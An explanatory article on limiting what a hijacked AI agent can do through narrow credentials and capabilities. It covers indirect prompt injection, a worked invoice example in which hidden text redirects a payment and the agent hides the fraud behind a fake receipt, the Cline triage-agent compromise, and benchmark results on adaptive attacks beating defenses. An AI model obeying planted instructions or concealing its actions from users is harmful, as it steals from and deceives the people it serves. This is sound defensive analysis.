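# Authorization that limits what a hijacked AI agent can do

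## What can an attacker do with an agent that is already authorized?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and issuing tool calls. A tool call is a request to run an operation with specific arguments, such as searching a particular mailbox for invoices, sending a message to a given address or paying a set sum into an account. People use agents to write software, sort customer requests and handle office paperwork. Most of this work requires credentials, which a mail provider or a bank will accept as proof that somebody has allowed the agent to act.

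An agent can be hijacked partway through a task because it reads text that strangers wrote, and its credentials keep working when that happens. People who design authorization for agents therefore try to limit what the credentials allow, for which purposes and for how long, so that an attacker who takes over the agent gains little.

### How planted instructions reach the model

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. If it's a tool call, the software runs the operation, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, which can take hundreds of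 tool calls.

The text of an email or a web page ends up in the same stream as the user's request. Codex labels messages in the prompt with roles that indicate how much weight the model should give them, but these labels are just more input and don't isolate anything. David C contrasts this with ordinary databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can send a database a query with a marked slot for outside text, and the database will never run the text in that slot as a command. A language model has no such slot, since it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far. A job applicant can therefore hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate, and the model may act on it.

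In indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. If the attempt works, the agent is hijacked, which means the attacker chooses its tool calls while its credentials remain valid.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and calls language models "inherently confusable". His point is more about guarantees than about how often attacks succeed. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, and attackers' success rates vary a great deal between models and tests. But even if a model ignores those instructions nearly every time, it gives a bank no protection the one time it doesn't. The article recommends planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and putting the limits in ordinary software outside the model.

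### What the credentials say

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. On the web, people usually use OAuth to give an application some of their authority. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft of the next version, describes OAuth as a way for an application to obtain limited access to a resource on behalf of the resource's owner, who approves the access first. Anyone who has clicked "allow" when an app asked to read their calendar has probably used it. Short labels called scopes, such as "files:read", define the limits.

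After the approval, the application receives an access token, typically a bearer token. Any party that has a bearer token can use it (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*), just as anyone with a cinema ticket can get in, regardless of who bought it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, relies on OAuth for permissions. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. When a tool provider uses it over the web, the agent's software attaches a bearer token to every request, and the provider's server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for that server. The server can also refuse a request if the token's scopes don't cover it. These checks don't cover why the agent made the request.

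Under the specification, developers should request only the scopes they need. If a task turns out to need more, the software should request a new token that covers both the old and new scopes, so that the agent keeps the permissions it already had. This is convenient, but it also means that permissions tend to accumulate as a task goes on.

### An invoice with hidden text

Suppose an assistant is an agent with access to a user's mail and bank. The user asks it to pay supplier A's March invoice of 1,200 euros to the account on file and to mail the receipt to the accountant.

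1. The user types the request, and the session begins. A session is the period from the user's request to the end of the task, during which the agent holds credentials. (MCP once had technical sessions of its own, between agent software and tool servers, but the July 2026 version dropped them, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced.)
2. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the March invoice and opens the attached PDF.
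3. The software extracts the text of the PDF and appends it to the prompt. Most of it is an ordinary invoice. A few lines in white on a white background tell the agent to pay a different account and to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address.
4. The model chooses its next tool call. In a normal run it looks up supplier A's account, orders the payment and mails the receipt. In the attacked run it follows the white text.

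The hijack happens at step 4. The attacker might be a crooked supplier, someone who broke into the supplier's mail, or a stranger who sent a convincing fake, but what happens next is the same. The agent still has the same tokens it had before the hijack, so the bank and the mail provider have no reason to treat them differently.

The attacker's options now depend on what those tokens permit. For example, the bank might cap payments through the agent at 10,000 euros a day and set no other condition.

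| Credential | What it permits | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, reading | Every message and attachment in the mailbox | Finding one invoice |
| Mail, sending | Any message to any address, in the user's name | One receipt, to the accountant |
| Bank | Any payment to any account, up to 10,000 euros a day | One payment of 1,200 euros to supplier A's account on file |

The attacker used the white text to ask for a payment and the mailbox, but could have asked for more. The agent could send 10,000 euros instead of 1,200. It could write to the user's customers from the user's real address to announce new bank details. It could also forward password-reset messages as they arrive, which would give the attacker access to accounts that the agent never had access to. It could then email the accountant a plausible receipt so that nobody investigates for a week. But it could not touch the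 user's cloud storage, for example, because no token in the session covers it.

### Who the attacker is

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker can and can't do, is fairly narrow. The attacker controls some of the content the agent reads, and can prepare it knowing exactly which tools the agent has. The user is honest, and the attacker does not control the tools, the cryptographic keys that protect the credentials, or the reference monitor. A reference monitor is a check outside the model that every protected tool call must pass through, such as a program that inspects each payment order before it goes to the bank.

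It is safest to assume that the attacker fully controls the model from the moment of the hijack. In a real hijack, the model may follow only half of the planted text and then return to the invoice. But a limit that works against full control also works against partial control, so nobody has to guess how persuasive the planted text will be.

A thief who copies the bank token can use it from another machine, without the agent and perhaps without a reference monitor in the way, until the token expires or somebody cancels it. Engineers can guard against this by tying the token to a secret key on the user's machine, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. This doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent is the token's rightful holder and presents it from the user's machine.

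The attacker considered here is not a malicious user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a company insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Limiting the agent to what the user requested would not help in this case, because the request itself is the attack.

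The same guidance describes a scenario much closer to the invoice case. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do anything the agent is permitted to do, including changing contracts and approving payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy. The scenario is invented, and the attacker gets in through a compromised tool, which the narrower threat model excludes. But once the attacker is in, the loss has the same cause as in the invoice case: the organization had given the agent much more access than any single purchase required.

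### Permitted effects and granted effects

It helps to have a simple way of stating what a good design would achieve. Call a change or disclosure outside the agent an effect: a payment, a sent message, an edited file. The user's request comes with a grant, the authority that the user delegates for this task, with its conditions. Let G be the set of effects that the user granted, and let A(t) be the set of effects that the agent's credentials permit at time t. A hijack at time t gives the attacker the use of all of A(t). The aim is then to keep A(t) inside G for the whole session,

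A(t) ⊆ G for every t,

and to keep G small.

In the invoice case, G contains only one payment and one message. A(t) contains every payment under the cap and every message anyone could write. The attacker's two demands are both in A(t) but outside G, and a design that met the condition would block both.

The second half of the aim matters as much as the first. If the user had said "deal with my invoices, pay whatever they ask", a payment to the account named in a fraudulent invoice would arguably fall within the grant. A(t) would be within G, but the user would still lose the money. The condition must also hold at every moment. Once the agent has paid supplier A, a second payment of 1,200 euros to the same account is a new effect that nobody requested, so the permission to pay should end with the first payment.

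The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar view by considering how agents are tested. It distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the effects it has authority to produce, and argues that evaluators should look at both what the agent did and which unauthorized effects remain possible. If an agent reads the invoice and ignores the white text, the model has resisted the attack, but A(t) is as large as before.

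G is hard to write down because users state goals and seldom list effects. The agent in the example can't know which message holds the invoice until it has searched the mailbox, so it has to be able to read more than it will use. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions in advance. A partial answer is to limit where the agent can send what it reads. If it can search the whole mailbox but send mail only to the accountant, an attacker will find it much harder to get the contents out.

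None of this prevents a hijack. Even if A(t) equalled G, the agent in step 4 could leave supplier A unpaid, send the accountant nonsense, or falsely tell the user that all went well. Booth and colleagues ask separately about controls that prevent prompt injection and controls that reduce its impact, and authorization is the second kind.

### The Cline compromise

Readers of a token's labels can easily underestimate A(t). Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool of the same name, learned this in February 2026.

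According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up an agent on 21 December 2025 to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, the site where it keeps its code. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude and could execute shell commands. Any GitHub user could start it by filing a report, and the report's title went directly into the prompt. Its GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write on the reports. But the agent's job shared a store of temporary files with the nightly job that published new versions of the software. Someone who could run commands in the first job could leave doctored files for the second, which had access to the publishing credentials.

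Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). In Khan's own copy of the project, Claude ran a planted command in every test. Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January, tried several more times to reach Cline, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript software. The registry's management page showed no active tokens, so Cline thought the job was done.

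On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The registry accepted the release because the token was valid. The damage was slight, as the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, when people installed or updated the tool. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

It is less certain than some retellings suggest that the agent was hijacked. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the report-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline describes the same route as one an attacker could have taken. If the intruder did take it, they hijacked the agent first and later relied on a stolen token, because by 17 February the agent had been gone for eight days. Either way, Khan's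 analysis and Cline's account agree on what a hijacker could do through the agent. Its GitHub token allowed it to read code and comment on reports, and a hijacker could use the shared files to get from there to publishing software under Cline's name. Khan reproduced only the first step, the planted command.

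## How often can agents still be hijacked?

Khan's planted command worked every time against a copy of Cline's report-sorting agent, but that was only one agent in one setup. For a more general answer, researchers build test scenarios, attack agents in them repeatedly, and report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Published rates for fairly recent models range from 0% to more than 90%. Much of the spread comes from how hard the testers try and what they count as a case, so the rates mean little without the test designs. All the agents below ran without an authorization layer.

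### AgentDojo's fixed attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that much later work starts from. It simulates an office suite, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank, each with made-up data and tools for reading and changing it. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task. The user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill that sits in a text file. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to an outside account. The attack text goes in preset places in the data where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The agent encounters the attack when it reads that data while working on the user task.

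After the run, ordinary code checks whether the simulated bank shows the payment the user wanted and, separately, whether it shows the transfer to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They combined 97 user tasks with the attackers' goals to get 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to more than 900 cases.

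In 2024, the attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out.

These attacks used stock wording that was not tailored to the model or its defences. By mid-2025 that kind of attack no longer worked on new leading models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). A buyer can therefore learn very little today from a low score on the original attacks, but the scenarios are still useful. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) replaced the fixed text with attacks that a model rewrites after each failure, and these reached the attacker's goal in more than 70% of AgentDojo scenarios.

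### Attackers who adapt

The turning point was *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences with a method of attack chosen for each. Most of the defences had published attack success rates near zero. The automated attacks ran in a loop that proposed some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result, and used the score to write a better version. An attack that the attacker revises in response to the particular model or defence is called an adaptive attack.

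Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them only change the prompt, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search got past both more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Four defences put a separate detector around the model. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard failed 71% of the time.

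MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. It raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again, since those calls must have come from the outside text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when they did.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

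Two of the twelve defences address jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and the rates come from several benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers deliberately gave themselves plenty of computing power. They established that a well-resourced attacker can break these defences, but not how little computing power would be enough.

### The Gray Swan arena

Gray Swan, a security company, pays members of the public to attack AI agents. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) reports that attackers in an early contest broke every agent, succeeding in about one of every 25 chats. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%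 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that didn't mention or hint at it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those it gave no hint of it in the final answer. The 16% figure matters more for authorization, because a payment to the wrong account has gone out whether or not the user hears about it.

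The denominator also matters because it includes every half-formed idea that somebody typed in and abandoned. Counted by scenario, the contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But they had help that an outsider would usually lack, since they could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call to aim for.

Newer models resist the contestants' attacks far better. Kurakin and colleagues report that less than 1% of the attacks from the arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and suggest that human attackers may be nearing the limit of what they can do, especially against Gemini. But this test replayed old attacks on new models, so it is good evidence that developers have fixed the vulnerabilities they know about, and weaker evidence about what a person could find with a week to develop new attacks.

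### Google DeepMind's cooperating attackers

In a November 2026 study, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether prompt injection was solved or attackers were just too weak. The study uses 100 synthetic scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session. The agent has tools for tutoring and also for health records, which the task doesn't require. The attacker's text arrives in the booking tool's last response and tries to make the agent record a specific blood pressure and heart rate.

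Each goal is likewise a single tool call that has nothing to do with the user's task and need not harm anyone. The researchers wanted to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognizes a crime. They also point out that routine, harmless steps can add up to a ransomware attack, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

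Only the model's next turn is scored, and it gets 0 if the model calls the wrong tool or none. Calling the right tool earns 0.4, and the other 0.6 is split equally among the arguments. A tenth of each argument's share is for including the argument, and the rest is for its value. Numbers have to match exactly, while text earns partial credit for similarity. An attack succeeds only if the score is above 0.99, so recording a heart rate of 70 instead of 64 is a failure. The attacker can still see from the partial score that it is close.

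The attackers were sixteen copies of a language model in eight teams of two. Each team started from a strategy in a library that the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model. The attackers could post notes on a shared whiteboard and look up the best attempts so far. Each attacker had 20 attempts, for a total of 320 per scenario.

When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and defender, the defending model resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over the full 320. It was by far the most robust model in the study. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% of scenarios over 150 attempts and 10% over 320. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted in 1% over 320. The quality of the attacker also made a large difference. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts.

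An attack succeeded in 34% of scenarios, but that figure doesn't measure how often Gemini 4 Argon would send a user's money to a thief. A model might well record a stray heart rate but refuse an unexplained bank transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks rarely worked when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing out a login code. The invoice attack may be harder to spot, since the user did ask the agent to pay an account.

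Google also switched off the protections it normally runs outside the Gemini models. In a smaller experiment with those protections on, a version of the same attack succeeded against an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. That experiment also used a weaker attacking model and a much smaller budget, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the protections.

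Measured resistance also depends on which techniques the attacker tries. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to a single family of techniques. The general search had missed many of the attacks in that family that would have worked.

### Attacks from real websites

Researchers write most test attacks, but *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from injections found on live websites. The researchers collected more than 32,000 pages containing them, all read by a deployed browser agent between September 2025 and September 2026. They ran seven models on 1,024 tasks. Each model first faced the original injection. If that failed, an automated attacker studied the run and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all.

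| Model | Original injection | State-changing goals, adapted | Answer-only goals, adapted | All goals, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 7.9% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 28.5% | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 59.5% | 86.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 83.5% | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 82.1% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 90.0% | 96.9% | 95.0% |
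| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.4% |

The attacks people currently plant on websites mostly fail, but they become dangerous once someone works to adapt them. GPT-5.5 had the lowest hijacking rate of any model before adaptation, and it was still hijacked in about two thirds of tasks afterwards.

An attack with an answer-only goal tries to change what the agent tells the user, for instance by making it recommend the wrong product. An attack with a state-changing goal tries to make the agent alter something in an application. State-changing attacks succeed less often, and the gap is widest for the most robust models, about fivefold for Claude Sonnet 5. This is encouraging for anyone worried about payments, but 7.9% is still a high success rate for attacks that could move money. A single overall rate can mix these two different problems, and limits on credentials mainly help with state-changing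 attacks.

A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models on the same pages twice, once asking them whether the page contained an injection and once giving them a task to carry out. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the model had flagged it in the other test.

### What the developers report

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) with Shade, Gray Swan's automated adaptive attacker, and published the results in the model's system card. In coding tasks with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Without extended thinking, the figures were 0.7% and 17.5%. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, Shade never succeeded, and Anthropic said it would build stronger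 attacks.

The next card shows how much the setting matters. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. These rates may not mean that Opus 4.6 resists attacks less well than its predecessor, because Anthropic had promised harder attacks.

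Later Claude models improved again. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July, across 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* found further improvement in September's system card.

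Some of the gain in browsers comes from software around the model. In Anthropic's own browser tests, an attacker who combined known techniques succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and 1.4% of the time once Anthropic added its improved safeguards.

Google's sub-1% rate on old arena attacks comes from the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the table above comes from outside the company. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

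These tests don't allow a direct comparison between the companies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Shade test built on 85 recorded agent runs, warns that Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models and that a run recorded with one model can behave oddly when replayed on another.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

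1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be higher, at 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100.

These figures come from a Gray Swan test, whose results Anthropic's card presents as a chart. Gray Swan took attacks from an earlier arena contest, kept the ones that worked on several models, and measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. That selection helps explain why the single-attempt rate is so much higher than the 0.5% from the later contest, which also counted failed drafts. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the same three numbers to Shade's coding tests. This must be a mix-up, because the card lists those tests separately, with the much lower rates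 given above.

The formula overshoots because it assumes the same 4.7% success rate in every scenario. In some scenarios the attacker has almost no chance, and a hundred similar attacks will fail for the same reason. Suppose Opus 4.5 resists every attack in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.46% chance of success. The average is still 4.7%, but the attacker succeeds at least once in 34% of all scenarios after 10 attempts and in just under 63%, the maximum possible, after 100. Other splits would fit the reported figures about as well, and any mixture of easy and hard scenarios makes success over repeated attempts less likely than the formula predicts.

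An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more often than independent attempts would. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, 0.59% of the original injections succeeded against Kimi K2. At that rate, 64 independent attempts per task would succeed on 32% of tasks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 95%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation predicts 73%, but the attacker succeeded on 31%. A single-attempt rate can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate what a persistent attacker will achieve.

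The fraudster in the invoice case can rehearse on a copy of the user's assistant and send only what worked, even though the user will open the March invoice just once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Such an attack may stop working when the developer releases a new model, so the fraudster would need to use it fairly soon.

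The fraudster can also mail the same PDF to 10,000 people without testing it first. If the text hijacks 0.5% of their assistants, the fraudster controls 50 agents. With the bank token from the example, each could send 10,000 euros a day, for a total of 500,000 euros a day.

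## What is a confused deputy, and what do capabilities change?

In the invoice case, the bank carries out the attacker's payment because it checks only whether the agent is allowed to make payments, which it is. Programmers ran into the same failure decades before language models, in a program that nobody had hijacked. One answer was the capability, and several tokens that engineers now propose for agents build on that idea.

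### The compiler at Tymshare

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept its compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging output. The staff also had the compiler record statistics about which language features people used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write any file in its own directory.

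The same directory held the company's billing information in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its own authority for a person who lacks that authority. In one case, a user did this just by typing a file name.

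Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX didn't exist when programmers wrote the output code. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct until the staff gave the compiler its licence.

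A stricter check on the compiler's identity would not have helped either. The operating system received a program, a file name and an operation, and these were the same whether the compiler was recording statistics or following a user's instruction. If Tymshare had narrowed the licence so that the compiler could write only (SYSX)STAT, the bills would have been safe, but a user could still have wiped out the statistics by typing that file name. The compiler needed permission to write the file, so no rule about what it may write could distinguish proper use from improper use.

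Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the user's authority, so a request for the billing file would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access. At one point the rules for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

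### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for permission that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to doors without keys, which open if the right person walks up. Unix programs open files this way. The program supplies a file name, and the system decides whether to allow access based on the user account the program runs under.

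Agents commonly work this way too. The model issues a tool call with a payee and an amount, and the software around it attaches the bank token regardless of why the model made the call. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, points out that an agent connected to several tool servers gains the authority of all of them. If one server provides email and another can run commands on the user's machine, an instruction planted in an email can trigger a command.

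### References that carry permission

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and permits specified operations on it. Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), traces the idea to an operating-system design that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published in the mid-1960s. In their design, the system keeps a protected list of capabilities for each computation. A program uses a capability by giving its position in the list, and it can't forge one because it can't write to the list directly.

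In a capability system, Tymshare's operators would have given the compiler a capability to write the statistics file when they installed it. A user who started the compiler would have passed it a second capability, for the output file. The compiler would have used the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, without handling file names. To overwrite the bills, a user would have needed a capability for the billing file, which users would not have had. The statistics would have been safe from users for the same reason, even though the compiler could write to them.

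This case convinced Hardy that capabilities were necessary, and Hardy's company later built KeyKOS, an operating system based on them. Its developers had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but the finished systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with conventional permissions, because one mechanism replaced many. Hardy also warned that systems that add capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes get the disadvantages of both. This warning applies to agents because their tools are mostly built on ordinary accounts and tokens.

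Miller turned this practice into a general model, in which everything is an object and objects affect each other only by sending messages along references. An object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

- It has the reference when the system starts.
- It creates the other object, and at that moment holds the only reference to it.
- Its own creator supplies the reference when creating it.
- A third object, which already has references to both, sends one of them to the other.

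A programming language that follows the model must also stop programs from making up memory addresses or communicating through shared global variables. Standard Java, for example, does not meet this requirement.

Miller sums up the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references leads from an agent to the user's cloud storage, no sequence of messages will create one. An attacker can make the agent include the storage's address in any number of tool calls, but the address is only text and gives no access.

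Miller also distinguishes permission from authority. Suppose one program has permission to write to the system's password file and a second does not. If the first writes whatever the second requests, the second has authority to change the file without having permission. Similarly, the attacker in the invoice case has no bank token and isn't on any list of people who may use the account, but they can send mail that the agent reads, and the agent can order payments. Cline's report-sorting agent also lacked permission to publish but had authority over publishing through the shared files.

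An engineer can work out how far authority could spread by looking at the references alone and assuming that every program will do the worst it can. This is safe, but it rules out many harmless arrangements, so Miller also considers how some programs behave. For example, a small forwarding program could hold the full reference to the bank and pass on only payments to supplier A. The agent would get a reference to the forwarder but not to the bank. The engineer can then assume the worst about the agent and rely only on the forwarder, which is a few lines of code that people can read and test.

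### Objections to capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* answers three objections, one of which is that capabilities are just conventional permissions in another form. Permissions can be shown as a table with a row for each user, a column for each file, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access control list, the conventional method, stores each column with its file, while a capability system stores the same information as rows, each with its user.

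Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how permissions change and how programs name things. With access control lists, a program gives a file name and the system looks up the permission separately, so one person can supply the name while another person's permission opens the file, as happened at Tymshare. Access control lists also become hard to maintain when the set of users keeps changing, so in practice the system treats every program a person runs as that person. Capability systems can give each running copy of a program its own permissions, so an agent paying an invoice could have different permissions from a copy of the same agent booking a flight.

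Another objection is that capabilities spread out of control, because a holder can always pass them on. Boebert made an influential version of this argument in 1984. In his example, a system has a secret level and a public level, and secret programs may read public memory but must not write to it. A public program stores its capability for writing to public memory in that same memory. A secret program reads the capability and can then copy secrets into public memory.

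Miller and colleagues answer that this works only if capabilities are ordinary data. Most capability systems store capabilities separately from data, so permission to read data from a piece of memory doesn't include permission to take capabilities out of it. A program in these systems also needs a reference to the recipient before it can pass on a capability.

This is a good answer for an operating system, but it doesn't cover the tokens that agents use. Miller and colleagues accept that capabilities spread freely when they are strings of bits or signed certificates that anybody can copy, and an OAuth token is such a string. If a hijacked agent can see its bank token and message a stranger, it can send the stranger the token. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping tokens in the software around the model and out of the prompt.

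The remaining objection is that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues reply that the giver can hand over a reference to a forwarder and switch the forwarder off later.

The USENIX Security conference rejected the paper, as Miller (2003) told a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread*. In a mailing-list message titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter, who praised the paper but thought it "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the original model. That criticism seems unfair as applied to the forwarder, since Miller credits the forwarder to a 1974 design by Redell and shows that it needs nothing beyond what Dennis and Van Horn had proposed. The criticism is stronger against the reply to Boebert, which depends on a separation between capabilities and data that tokens on the internet don't have.

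### When the deputy is hijacked

Tymshare's compiler wrote the wrong file, though nobody had tampered with it, because it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using. Capabilities would have let it do that. They don't solve the problem of a hijacked agent, because the attacker chooses which capability the agent uses. Tymshare's first repair wouldn't help either. If an agent had to declare whose authority it was acting on, the attacker would have it declare the user's.

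Miller and colleagues write that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it, even in ordinary programs. For example, a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still give the wrong person access to the wrong resource. The program has to keep track of what each capability is for, and a hijacked agent can't be relied on to do that.

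But capabilities still limit what the agent can reach. Suppose the assistant in the invoice case has one capability to read the mailbox, another to pay supplier A up to 1,200 euros, and a third to send messages to the accountant. The white text supplies a different account number and an outside email address. No capability lets the agent pay that account or write to that address, so both attacks fail. The agent could still send the accountant private messages that have nothing to do with the invoice.

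This works only because each capability fixes the recipient. If the bank instead issued a capability for "payments from this account" and took the payee's account number as an argument in each tool call, the attacker could put in any number, just as the user at Tymshare could type any file name. In Miller's model a number is data, so anyone who knows it can use it. Tool calls normally carry recipients as text, so developers who wrap an existing payment tool in a capability will get this weaker version.

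Capabilities that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the user also asks the agent to answer a question from supplier A, and the agent gets a capability to write to the supplier. If the supplier planted the white text, it can use that text to make the agent send back the contents of the mailbox. The user granted the agent both the reading and the writing, so every reference is valid. To prevent this, a developer could split the work so that the part that writes to the supplier has no access to the mailbox.

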